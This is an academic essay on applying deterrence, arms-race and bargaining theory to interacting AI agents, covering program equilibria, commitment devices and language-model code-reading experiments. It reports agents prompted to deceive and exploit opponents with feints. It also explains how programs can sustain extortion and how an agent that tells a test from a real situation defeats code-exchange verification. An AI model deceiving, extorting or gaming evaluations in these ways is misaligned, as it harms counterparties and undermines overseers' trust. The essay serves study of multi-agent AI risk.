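# Deterrence and arms races among interacting AI systems: which models go beyond analogy

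## Deterrence, arms races and alliances: the concepts, and when a model is more than an analogy

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening whoever would take it with failure or harm. In an arms race, rivals build up their weapons in response to one another, and in an alliance, parties promise each other support against outsiders. All three concepts come from the study of war and diplomacy, and writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed them to describe how AI systems interact. Such a system, called an agent, is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of advanced agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to commanders in battle. It lists conflict between agents with different goals, including coercion and extortion, among the main ways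 such groups can fail.

Deterrence, arms races and alliances are concepts from the theory of states, and AI programs are unlike states. They have no territory, and their owners can copy them, rewrite them or switch them off. Whether the concepts explain anything about programs depends on what each one requires.

### Threats and what makes them work

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) treated the power to hurt as a kind of bargaining power. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) explains Schelling's terms for military officers. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep an adversary from starting something. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make an adversary do something, which includes stopping what it has already begun. Both are forms of coercion and leave the decision with the target, whereas an actor using brute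 force takes or destroys what it wants, whatever the other side decides. An agent that deletes a rival's files has used brute force. If the agent instead threatens to delete them unless the rival stays out of the agent's files, and the rival stays out because of the threat, the agent has deterred it.

Compellence is harder than deterrence. It needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can put off complying forever. The target also has to give way publicly, whereas a deterred party can always claim that it never meant to attack. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time.

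Deterrence by punishment threatens the target with harm that outweighs the gain from acting, while deterrence by denial makes the action unlikely to succeed. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces this distinction to Glenn Snyder's work of 1961. The owner of a computer network can use denial by building strong defences, and can add punishment by threatening to disable the servers of anyone who breaks in.

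Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, stated the underlying logic as a comparison of expected values: the threat has to make defiance worth less to the target than compliance. In its simplest form, a threat deters when

*chance that the threatener carries it out × harm > gain from acting.*

Suppose an action would bring its author 10 and the threatened harm is 30. The threat works if 30*p* > 10, so the target must believe in it with a probability *p* above one third. At *p* = 0.2 the expected harm is 6 and the action still pays. At *p* = 0.5 it is 15 and the action does not. Denial changes the right-hand side. If better defences cut the chance of success to one half, the expected gain drops to 5, and a probability just above one sixth is enough. (All this assumes that the offender keeps its gain even while suffering the punishment. If retaliation wipes out a gain of 10 as well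 as costing 30, the first threshold falls from one third to one quarter.)

The simple condition ignores the possibility that a target will be harmed even if it complies. Schelling insisted that a threat has to carry a promise to spare the target if it complies, and Biddle points out that a target that will suffer either way has no reason to concede. Let *q* be the probability the target assigns to being harmed even if it complies. Its expected loss from holding back is then 30*q*, so the threat deters only if *p* − *q* exceeds one third. If *q* is one half, *p* has to exceed five sixths. If *q* is two thirds or more, no threat of this size can deter, however certain it is.

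Credibility is the *p* in the formula, as estimated by the target. The target has to believe that the threatener can carry out the threat and would want to. The willingness can be hard to believe, because retaliation usually harms the retaliator in some way and comes too late to prevent the original act. During the Cold War, few people doubted that the United States would retaliate for a nuclear attack on itself, but, as Biddle notes, it was much less clear that it would risk its own cities for Paris or Bonn.

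That doubt is the central problem of alliances. An alliance is an agreement between parties to pursue shared interests, typically with a promise to fight on each other's behalf. The promise deters outsiders only if they expect an ally to accept heavy losses for somebody else. One remedy is a commitment device, which is anything that visibly binds a party to a future action. Schelling saw the US Congress's 1955 resolution on Formosa (Taiwan) as such a device because it strengthened the obligation it announced by making it so humiliating to back down. Software might bind parties more tightly than a resolution does, for instance when each side can read the other's program before acting, which theorists study as program games.

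### Three games

Game theory reduces such situations to a table of payoffs. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player is playing a best response, so none gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the games below, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. When only one defects, the defector's payoff is listed first.

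| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| One defects | 5, 0 | 5, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to either move. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, which leaves each player with 1 when both could have had 3. Repeating the game can change this, because each player can threaten to punish defection in later rounds. If a single defection ends cooperation for good, the defector gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, and the threat is enough to deter defection whenever the chance of another round is at least one half.

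Chicken takes its name from two drivers who race towards each other, where cooperating means swerving. A crash is the worst outcome for both, so the best response to a driver who will not swerve is to swerve. There are two equilibria in which one player yields and the other does not, and each player prefers the one in which the other yields. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel therefore wins, unless the other has just done the same. (In a third equilibrium both choose at random. With these payoffs each drives straight on two times in three, and they crash in four games out of nine.)

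The stag hunt comes from Rousseau, and the political scientist Robert Jervis made it a standard model of relations between states. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, the best result for everyone, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase a rabbit instead. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other.

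Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used these games to explain how states that want only to be safe can end up threatening one another. A security dilemma arises when the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other less safe and prompt it to respond. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, and when being cheated does little harm, since a party that can survive a betrayal can wait and see what the other does.

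Over time, the dilemma can produce an arms race, though a race can also start because one side actually wants conquest. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and end up in the same relative position as before. The memorandum recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

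### Who the parties are

Discussions of "AI deterrence" conflate situations that involve different parties. In the best-known situation, the parties are governments competing over AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of an intense security dilemma between the United States and China, driven by the prospect that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability could dominate everyone else.

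Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed a form of deterrence for this contest, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. States would sabotage any rival project that aims at dominance through AI, and because every state expects this, none would attempt such a project. Their escalation ladder climbs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes on datacentres, and finally to threats against assets unrelated to AI. They explicitly model the proposal on nuclear deterrence, and even advise building datacentres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Critics have challenged the analogy on several grounds. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that rivals could not monitor the red line and that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it, so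 deterrence by denial would fail and states would drift towards deterrence by punishment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that AI, unlike a warhead, keeps changing, and that as algorithms and chips improve, a dangerous project may no longer need the large datacentres that make it easy to hit. Nuclear deterrence also rests on the ability to strike back after an attack, but in the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) the loser of an AI race has no credible second strike.

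These are arguments about governments. Even a complete victory for either side would leave open whether two AI systems can deter each other.

AI systems may also advise states or act for them. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing systems could help start a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. Rendall and colleagues cite an earlier example of automating launch decisions, the Soviet "dead hand" system. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that handing retaliation to a machine may make the threat more credible, but that it weakens reassurance if nobody can call the machine back, or if the adversary is unsure whether anyone can. In the terms used above, deterrence depends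 on the gap between *p* and *q*, and automation may raise both.

Deterrence among AI systems, in the strict sense, means that the systems themselves are the parties. One agent makes a threat, another decides how to respond, and the threatened harm is to something the second agent's goal depends on, such as its earnings, its computing time or the completion of its task. The line between this case and deterrence among the people who use AI systems is blurred, since nearly every agent works for somebody. When researchers ask a language model (an AI system trained to continue text) to play a head of government in a simulated crisis, the weapons and grievances belong to an imaginary state, but the model chooses the moves. Such simulations therefore give some evidence of how the model handles threats, even if the role affects the result.

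### What it takes to go beyond analogy

In a 2025 essay published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin and two colleagues imagine states that deploy one AI agent to break into networks and another to defend them. The attacking agent might learn that bolder attacks get it further, the defending agent might learn that retaliating works better than fixing vulnerabilities, and the two might escalate to cyberattacks with real consequences. This scenario is plausible, but as it stands it is an analogy between a pair of learning programs and a pair of nervous states. An analogy applies a conclusion from one case to another because the two look alike. It can suggest where to look, but it doesn't show that the same cause is at work in both.

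Writing the story down as a game does not by itself make it more credible, because the game is only as well supported as its payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with the race between states. They first present it as its supporters see it, a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is always the better choice. They then argue that racing is more dangerous, and cooperation more rewarding, than its supporters admit. Changing the payoffs to match gives the stag hunt in the table above, which reverses the advice for the same players. They rightly warn readers to trust only the ordering of the numbers, but the two sides dispute that ordering.

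Unlike an analogy, a mechanistic model must use variables that someone can measure or set in actual AI systems, derive a prediction from them, and survive a test in which the experimenter changes the supposed cause. The imagined spiral could become such a model if researchers had a measure of aggressiveness, such as the share of an agent's actions that damage the other side's machines. They would record how this measure rises while both agents learn, then repeat the run with the defender's learning turned off. If the attacker's aggressiveness levels off in the second run, the agents had been driving each other's escalation. If it climbs just as fast, the attacker was only getting better at its task, and the first run was not an arms race.

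Deterrence theory could gain even more from tests of this kind. Biddle points out that when a state doesn't attack, nobody can know whether the threat deterred it, because it may never have intended to attack. Historians cannot rerun the Cold War without the missiles to find out, but an experimenter can often copy an AI agent, remove its opponent's ability to retaliate, and see whether the agent still holds back. In this respect, deterrence theory may be easier to test on programs than on states.

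A theorem whose assumptions no present system meets falls between an analogy and a mechanism. It is stronger than an analogy because its conclusion holds for anything that satisfies the assumptions, including software, but possibly nothing does. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) shows this difficulty in a simple case. It models a powerful AI system and the human authorities as players in a security dilemma with two equilibria, one peaceful and one in which each attacks the other. The result depends on Δ, the value to the AI of confrontation minus the value of staying peaceful. It follows from the definitions that the AI prefers to cooperate if Δ is negative and the humans trust it. Applying this result to a particular system requires finding its Δ, which is not given for a trained neural network.

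If two agents deter each other in a simulated market, the experiment shows only that deterrence can operate under that market's rules, with those learning methods and payoffs. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well such simulations match real deployments, where agents from different developers meet and nobody can hold one agent's behavior fixed to see how the other responds.

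## How one program can make a threat or promise that another believes

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is normally not credible. The players move at the same time, so neither can respond to the other, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. People can make such promises credible with contracts, reputations and repeated dealings. Programs have another option, because one program can read another's source code before either acts.

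A program game starts from an ordinary game, here the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 5 and 0 if one defects alone, 1 each if both defect). Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and these moves determine the players' payoffs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies are programs.

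### A program that checks for its own copy

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program instead, the texts no longer match, so the opposing program defects, and no program can earn more than 1 against a defector. Switching therefore lowers that player's payoff by at least 2, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium even though the players play the game only once.

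The threat is credible because the program cannot back out later. In the prisoner's dilemma, a threat to defect is believable even without the program, because defecting pays. The program gives the players a way to bind themselves to cooperate, which they otherwise lacked. In chicken, the threat is harder to believe because carrying it out means a crash. A driver might lack the resolve to do that, but a program can commit the driver to it in advance.

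The economist Preston McAfee had described the same program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, as Oesterheld (2022) notes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. All versions cooperate only if the two programs' texts are identical, a weakness Oesterheld explained in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. An extra space breaks the match, and so does an equivalent wording such as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The programs of two well-meaning programmers who have never spoken will therefore almost certainly defect against each other.

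Deterrence, under the earlier condition, depends on the gap between *p*, the chance of harm after defiance, and *q*, the chance of harm despite compliance. An exact-match program makes *p* equal to 1. But it also punishes nearly every program that would have cooperated but whose code is written differently, so for an independently written program *q* is also close to 1 and the gap is almost zero.

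A looser check is easy to fool. Oesterheld told Filan about a tournament held around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponents' text for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained the words and defected anyway.

### Proofs and simulations

A more robust program bases its choice on what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. It can determine the other program's behavior by reasoning about it or by running it.

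The reasoning version searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. When two such programs meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, and therefore on its own. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this circularity: if you can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then you can prove the statement.

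If the statement "both programs cooperate" were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and, by its own rule, cooperate too, so the statement would be true. Anyone can prove this implication from the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, the statement itself is then provable, so the programs find the proof and cooperate, even if their texts differ in spacing or word order. The search can be finite, because the result still holds if the programs check only proofs up to some sufficient length. By the same argument, programs that searched for a proof of defection, and defected on finding one, would both defect.

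Proofs are poorly suited to today's AI because, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Running the network is much easier, but two programs that each tried to simulate the other and copy its move would simulate each other without end.

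Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way for programs to simulate each other without looping forever. With a small probability *e*, his program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the simulated move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating, and every program further up the chain copies that move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, though here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

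On average the chain contains (1 − *e*)/*e* simulations, which is 99 if *e* is 0.01 and 2 if *e* is one third. A larger *e* therefore saves computing time, but it weakens the threat, because the program has a probability *e* of cooperating with any opponent without simulating it first.

Consider an opponent that always defects. With probability *e* it meets cooperation and earns 5, and otherwise it meets a copied defection and earns 1. Its expected payoff is

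5*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*.

Cooperating would have earned it 3, so constant defection doesn't pay as long as *e* is at most 1/2.

An opponent that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. Let it defect with probability *d*. The simulation draws its own random numbers, so the move that Oesterheld's program copies is independent of the move the opponent actually makes. Oesterheld's program therefore defects with probability (1 − *e*)*d*, and adding up the four possible outcomes gives the opponent

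3 − (1 − 3*e*)*d* − (1 − *e*)*d*².

Setting *d* to 1 recovers the constant defector's payoff, 1 + 4*e*. When *d* is small, the squared term is negligible, and the opponent gains by defecting occasionally unless 1 − 3*e* is at least zero, so *e* must be at most 1/3. At *e* = 0.4, a constant defector earns only 2.6, but a program that defects one time in six earns about 3.02, slightly more than an honest cooperator.

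The rule that the chance of punishment times the harm must outweigh the gain explains the difference. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2. Punishment takes a constant defector from 5 down to 1, a harm of 4, so a chance of one half is enough. An occasional defector usually suffers its punishment in a game where it is itself cooperating. It falls from 3 to 0, a harm of only 3, and the chance of punishment has to be two thirds. (Oesterheld's 2022 note gives a looser limit of 2/3 for *e*, because a lone defector there earns 4 instead of 5.)

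That note also shows that the two repairs are compatible, since the simulating program and the proof-searching programs cooperate with each other. Designers who have never met can thus choose different repairs, and their programs can still cooperate. The exact-match program, however, defects against all of these programs.

With three players, the simulating program breaks down because each program must simulate two others, and each simulation starts two more. Simulating just one opponent, picked at random, limits the number of simulations, but the program then can't tell whether an opponent that defects is cheating or punishing the third player for cheating. Cooper and colleagues repair the program by giving all players a shared stream of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go and lets each program look back over the whole simulated history. They also prove that, without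 shared randomness, no program of this kind can sustain every outcome that exact matching can.

### What conditional commitments can sustain

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, extended the idea from programs to commitment devices in general. Their examples include a shop's advertisement that it will match any competitor's price, and the lawyers hired by a divorcing couple, where a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Each party can still commit to nothing and play the ordinary game. The one restriction is that a device must respond to the other device, not to the move that device ends up making. Otherwise the commitments can contradict each other, as when two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50.

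A party's guaranteed minimum is the most it can secure when the other does its worst. By the theorem, every two-player game has a set of devices whose equilibria yield every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both parties at least their guaranteed minimum. The construction generalises Tennenholtz's program. Each device plays its part in the intended outcome if it meets the right counterpart, and otherwise does the other party as much harm as it can.

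Tennenholtz had already proved a version for programs that randomise separately. Kalai and colleagues added joint lotteries, which can raise payoffs considerably. In one of their games, a player who fights while the other gives way gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. Players who randomise separately and receive equal average payoffs can average at most 3.125 each. If they use a joint coin toss to decide who gives way, they average 5 each.

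In the prisoner's dilemma, the guaranteed minimum is 1, so the theorem allows mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, but also some very lopsided deals. In Oesterheld's example from the interview with Filan, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first gets 1.8 and the second 3.8. The second could cooperate only one time in three, which would leave the first with exactly 1 and give the second about 4.33. The first player still couldn't do better by changing its program, because the second would respond to any change by defecting, leaving the first with at most 1. The same kind of rule that sustained fair cooperation can therefore also sustain extortion.

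Commitments can also harm outsiders. Kalai and colleagues note that if every seller promises to match its competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price becomes each seller's best strategy, so customers pay more.

The theorem also does not determine which of these equilibria the players will reach. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. Each principal expects the other's program to give way and submits one that accepts only the principal's own preferred time, so no meeting takes place, even though each program could read the other perfectly. A player who foresees this has a reason to commit first.

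### How an actual AI system might commit

All these results assume that the programs are visible, cannot be changed after they are submitted, and fully determine what happens. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay from around 2020 by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, surveys ways advanced AI systems might come close to meeting these conditions and finds serious drawbacks in each.

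The most direct approach is for a program to have a design that others can read. Present AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, set by training. Lin, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) why one network can't simply take another as input. The first would have to grow to hold the second's parameters, and the second would then have to grow to hold the first's. Two networks that behave alike can also have completely different parameters. A very capable system might rebuild itself in a more readable form, but the essay's objection is that it could have changed something in its surroundings before anyone inspected it.

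A program can simulate another without having to read its code. A commenter on the essay suggests that two networks could exchange code and test each other in made-up situations, such as an opportunity for betrayal. This works only if the network being tested can't tell the test from a real situation. In Oesterheld's program, the simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one, but an agent that acts in the world might well notice the difference. Exchanging code also makes both sides easier to exploit. Oesterheld points out that firms keep their trading programs secret because a competitor could use the code against them.

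With a trusted verifier, the agents wouldn't have to understand each other. They could jointly build a system with far more computing power than any of them, solely to inspect them and certify their intentions. The obvious weakness is that the verifier would have to keep growing as the agents did, and the gains from their agreements would have to cover the resources it used. Even a verifier more intelligent than the agents might not understand them well enough. The essay mentions that scientists still can't explain most of the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, though another commenter replies that scientists know only how the neurons connect, not how strong the connections are, which weakens the comparison.

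Agents might instead rely on networks of trust. Suppose agent A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before. Then A and C can make agreements through B. This takes little effort, but it depends on which links exist, and each added link is another chance of error or deceit. Reputation is also limited as a basis for trust, because an agent that plans to cheat once, when the stakes are highest, has a strong incentive to be honest until then.

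Threats made through simple automatic devices, such as the Soviet "dead hand", are easier to believe because the devices are hard to misread. But a device that responds only to sensors can go off by mistake and can't represent a complicated agreement, and the agent that built it may have arranged a way around it. Delegation is more flexible. An owner can appoint an agent with different goals, as when a company makes its threat to fight newcomers more believable by rewarding a manager for staying in a market even at a loss. Outsiders then have to verify the delegate's goals, which is no easier than verifying the owner's if the delegate is another opaque network.

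Cryptography and secure hardware could prove that some of the assumptions of a program game hold. A developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a network so that others can later check whether it has changed, and some chips can sign a statement of which program they are running. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that make payments when set conditions are met, are even closer to a program game. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that they could carry out commitments that depend on other parties' contracts. But a contract controls only the assets placed under it. Proof that a particular network is running doesn't show what the network will do in a new situation, or that its owner has no second system that could act differently. Signed statements from a chip also require trust in its manufacturer.

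Most of these methods suit promises better than threats, because they need the other side's help. Someone who wants a trade will make the effort to verify an offer, but the target of extortion has good reason not to listen. The essay compares the extortionist to a kidnapper who looks for a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. An extortionist could bind itself anyway, but it might then have to harm itself by carrying out a threat that its target never took in. This makes the lopsided equilibria of the folk theorem harder to reach in practice than the fair ones. Simple automatic devices are the exception, since anyone can see what they do.

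### Language models that read each other's code

A language model's network is opaque, but the model can write its strategy as a short program that other models can read. Experiments published in 2025 tested how well this works.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They collected 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 percent when they had scrambled every name in the code.

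Accuracy at that level could be enough for deterrence. If a program cooperated with those it judged to be cooperators, defected against the rest, and misjudged each kind 12 percent of the time, a constant defector would earn 1.48 against it and a cooperator 2.64. But the test covered only how programs treat a harmless partner, and deterrence depends on how they react to defection. The programs also weren't written to fool a reader, and models did worse on programs that use randomness, as Oesterheld's does.

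Lin and colleagues tested whether a model can write a program in response to another player's program. They kept one player's program unchanged while o4-mini wrote the other's and improved it using error messages and scores, and then they switched sides. In three small games the players quickly reached the best joint outcome, even in one where the best choice gave each player a score of 11 and a mismatch could give each −30. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, some attempts came near the best possible score, but average results were unstable and fell in the later stages. The players' interests coincided in all these games, so neither had a reason to threaten the other. The model read the other player's code while writing, but the finished programs didn't read it when they ran, so they contained no conditional commitments of the kind Tennenholtz described.

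Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's second experiment is closer to a real program game. Agents based on Kimi-K2 wrote programs that took the opponent's code as input and played ten rounds per match. After each match, the agents saw their opponent's code and wrote new programs. There were ten runs of ten matches each. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which taking a coin of the opponent's colour costs the opponent two points.

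The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types.

How the programs used their access to code matters more for the theory. They inspected the opponent's code much more in the first match than in later ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves. Every match had ten rounds, so a program could punish defection without reading any code, and the cooperation in later matches is therefore mostly evidence of ordinary reciprocity. One-round matches or matched runs with the code hidden would isolate the effect of visible code, but the main experiments include neither.

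Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. The researchers describe the results as approximate program equilibria. That description is generous, because a program equilibrium has to withstand every program a player could submit, and the simulated population contained only three types of agent.

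## Why AI systems that could both gain from a bargain might still fight

Programs that can bind themselves have more ways to make a deal, and there is nearly always a deal worth making because fighting is wasteful. The two sides could agree beforehand on the result a fight would produce and keep the resources they would have used to fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war and asked what stops rational states from finding such a deal. His framework, the bargaining model of war, applies to any two parties, not just states, that can either divide something or fight over it.

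Suppose A and B want the same prize, worth 1, such as a block of computing time. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, but whoever wins, A loses *a* and B loses *b* in the fighting. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to fighting, and B prefers any division that gives A less than *p* + *b*. These limits are *a* + *b* apart, so as long as *a* + *b* is above zero, some divisions are better for both sides than fighting. In Fearon's example, two parties can split $100, or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31.

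This argument assumes a divisible prize and parties that don't enjoy gambling. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a better deal exists even without these assumptions. The parties could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as a fight would, without the waste of fighting. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who apparently allocated construction contracts this way. But the loser may decide to fight after all, so the real obstacle is that the parties can't commit to accepting the result.

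The security dilemma doesn't solve the puzzle either. Fearon pointed out that mutual fear alone doesn't explain why two sides can't strike a deal to avoid war. Conflict needs a further cause, such as hidden information, shifting power or an advantage in striking first.

### Hidden information

If each party in Fearon's example is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. Fearon argued that rational parties with the same information would agree on the odds, so they can disagree like this only if one side knows something the other doesn't.

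Milder uncertainty can also lead to a fight. Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for part of the $100, and fighting still costs each side $20. B is either strong, with a 70 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 percent chance, and only B knows which. A strong B will settle for $50 and a weak B for $10. A can demand $50, which B always accepts, or $90, which only a weak B accepts. If B is strong, the larger demand leads to a fight that is worth $10 to A. The larger demand still pays better on average if A thinks B is more likely to be weak than strong, so A makes it and fights whenever B is strong.

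A strong B would like to announce its strength, but a weak B would make the same announcement, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon showed that in a game of this kind, free announcements generally leave both A's demand and the risk of war unchanged. Costly signals such as mobilising troops can be informative, but often because they create a real risk of war. (*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports that communication made simulated wars between language models less common, but talk can also help players coordinate without revealing anything about strength.)

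An AI system might instead open part of its code or data to inspection. Sometimes the ability to prove strength is enough for every party's strength to become known, because the strongest parties prove theirs, the next strongest then do so to avoid being taken for weak, and so on. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case where this fails. A country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other side could then attack.

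In the $100 example, a strong B gets $50 whether it fights or proves its strength, because A would respond to the proof by demanding everything the two save by not fighting. If the proof would also expose a weak point, even a slight danger from that is enough to keep B from offering it, and the two fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is conditional disclosure. In their games, each player's commitment device also controls whether its owner's secret is revealed. B's device might reveal everything, but only if A's device is bound to accept an agreed division and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise, B's device reveals nothing and punishes A. A fight with a strong B would leave the two sides with a total of $60. These devices could instead give A $30 and B $70, which is $20 more for each.

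They proved that devices of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome, including any that wastes nothing, if it gives each player at least what it could secure while being punished by an opponent whose secret it doesn't know. The devices recognise only their exact counterparts, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a more flexible version from Oesterheld's simulating program. This version occasionally cooperates unconditionally, which a cheat can exploit a little. If the chance of this is 1 percent at each step, cheating gains at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game.

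The result depends on the strong assumptions that nobody can fake a disclosure, that the players start from the same probabilities and trust a common source of random numbers, and that each can bind itself to a device the others can read. Reading a program may also reveal its owner's private information before the owner has agreed to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested keeping strategy and private data in separate modules, or putting copies of the agents in a sealed box where they inspect each other and report only what the devices allow. They acknowledged that neither AI systems nor human institutions were transparent enough for this.

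The ability to reveal information can even do harm when an AI cannot commit. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games between an attacker and a defender in which adding a well-informed AI leaves the defender worse off. The AI would do better to commit to silence in advance, but once it has the information it has a reason to disclose it, so nobody believes it will stay silent.

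Hidden information is probably the easiest of the causes of conflict considered here to test on AI agents, because an experimenter decides what each agent knows. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues on negotiation with incomplete information. An agent trained by trial and error failed to reach agreement with people more often than a model trained to imitate people. The experiment varied how the agents were trained, not what they knew. A direct test would run the same agents with their private information hidden, fully disclosed or conditionally disclosed, and compare how often talks fail.

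### Shifting power

Bargains can also fail between parties that know everything about each other, if one of them is growing stronger. In a two-round version of the models Fearon and Powell used, each round has a prize of 1. Side A is growing stronger, so its chance of winning a fight rises from *p*₁ in the first round to *p*₂ in the second. Whoever wins a fight in the first round keeps both prizes, and each side bears its costs of fighting once.

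By attacking at once, B can expect 2(1 − *p*₁) − *b*. If it waits, the most it can get in the first round is the whole prize. In the second round A can get *p*₂ − *a* by fighting and won't settle for less, which leaves B with at most 1 − *p*₂ + *a*. B therefore attacks if

2(1 − *p*₁) − *b* > 1 + (1 − *p*₂ + *a*),

which simplifies to

*p*₂ − 2*p*₁ > *a* + *b*.

Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.7 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Attacking is worth 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7 to B, while the best possible peace is worth 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. B therefore attacks even if A offers it the whole first prize. If A's chance rose only to 0.35, peace would be worth up to 1.75 to B, and B could accept it.

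A would concede more to avoid the attack, which leaves it with an expected 0.1. If it could promise B slightly more than 0.7 of the second prize, B would hold back and A would keep nearly 0.3. But once the second round arrives, A can get 0.6 by fighting, so B doesn't believe the promise. As Fearon stressed, B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it fears that A will attack later.

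Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one round to the next by more than the surplus that peace saves. For example, if very patient parties bargain over an endless series of prizes and fighting destroys a fifth of the total, bargaining breaks down when one side's chance of winning jumps by more than 0.25 between rounds. The same rise spread over many rounds may not cause a breakdown, because the shift in any one round may never exceed the surplus.

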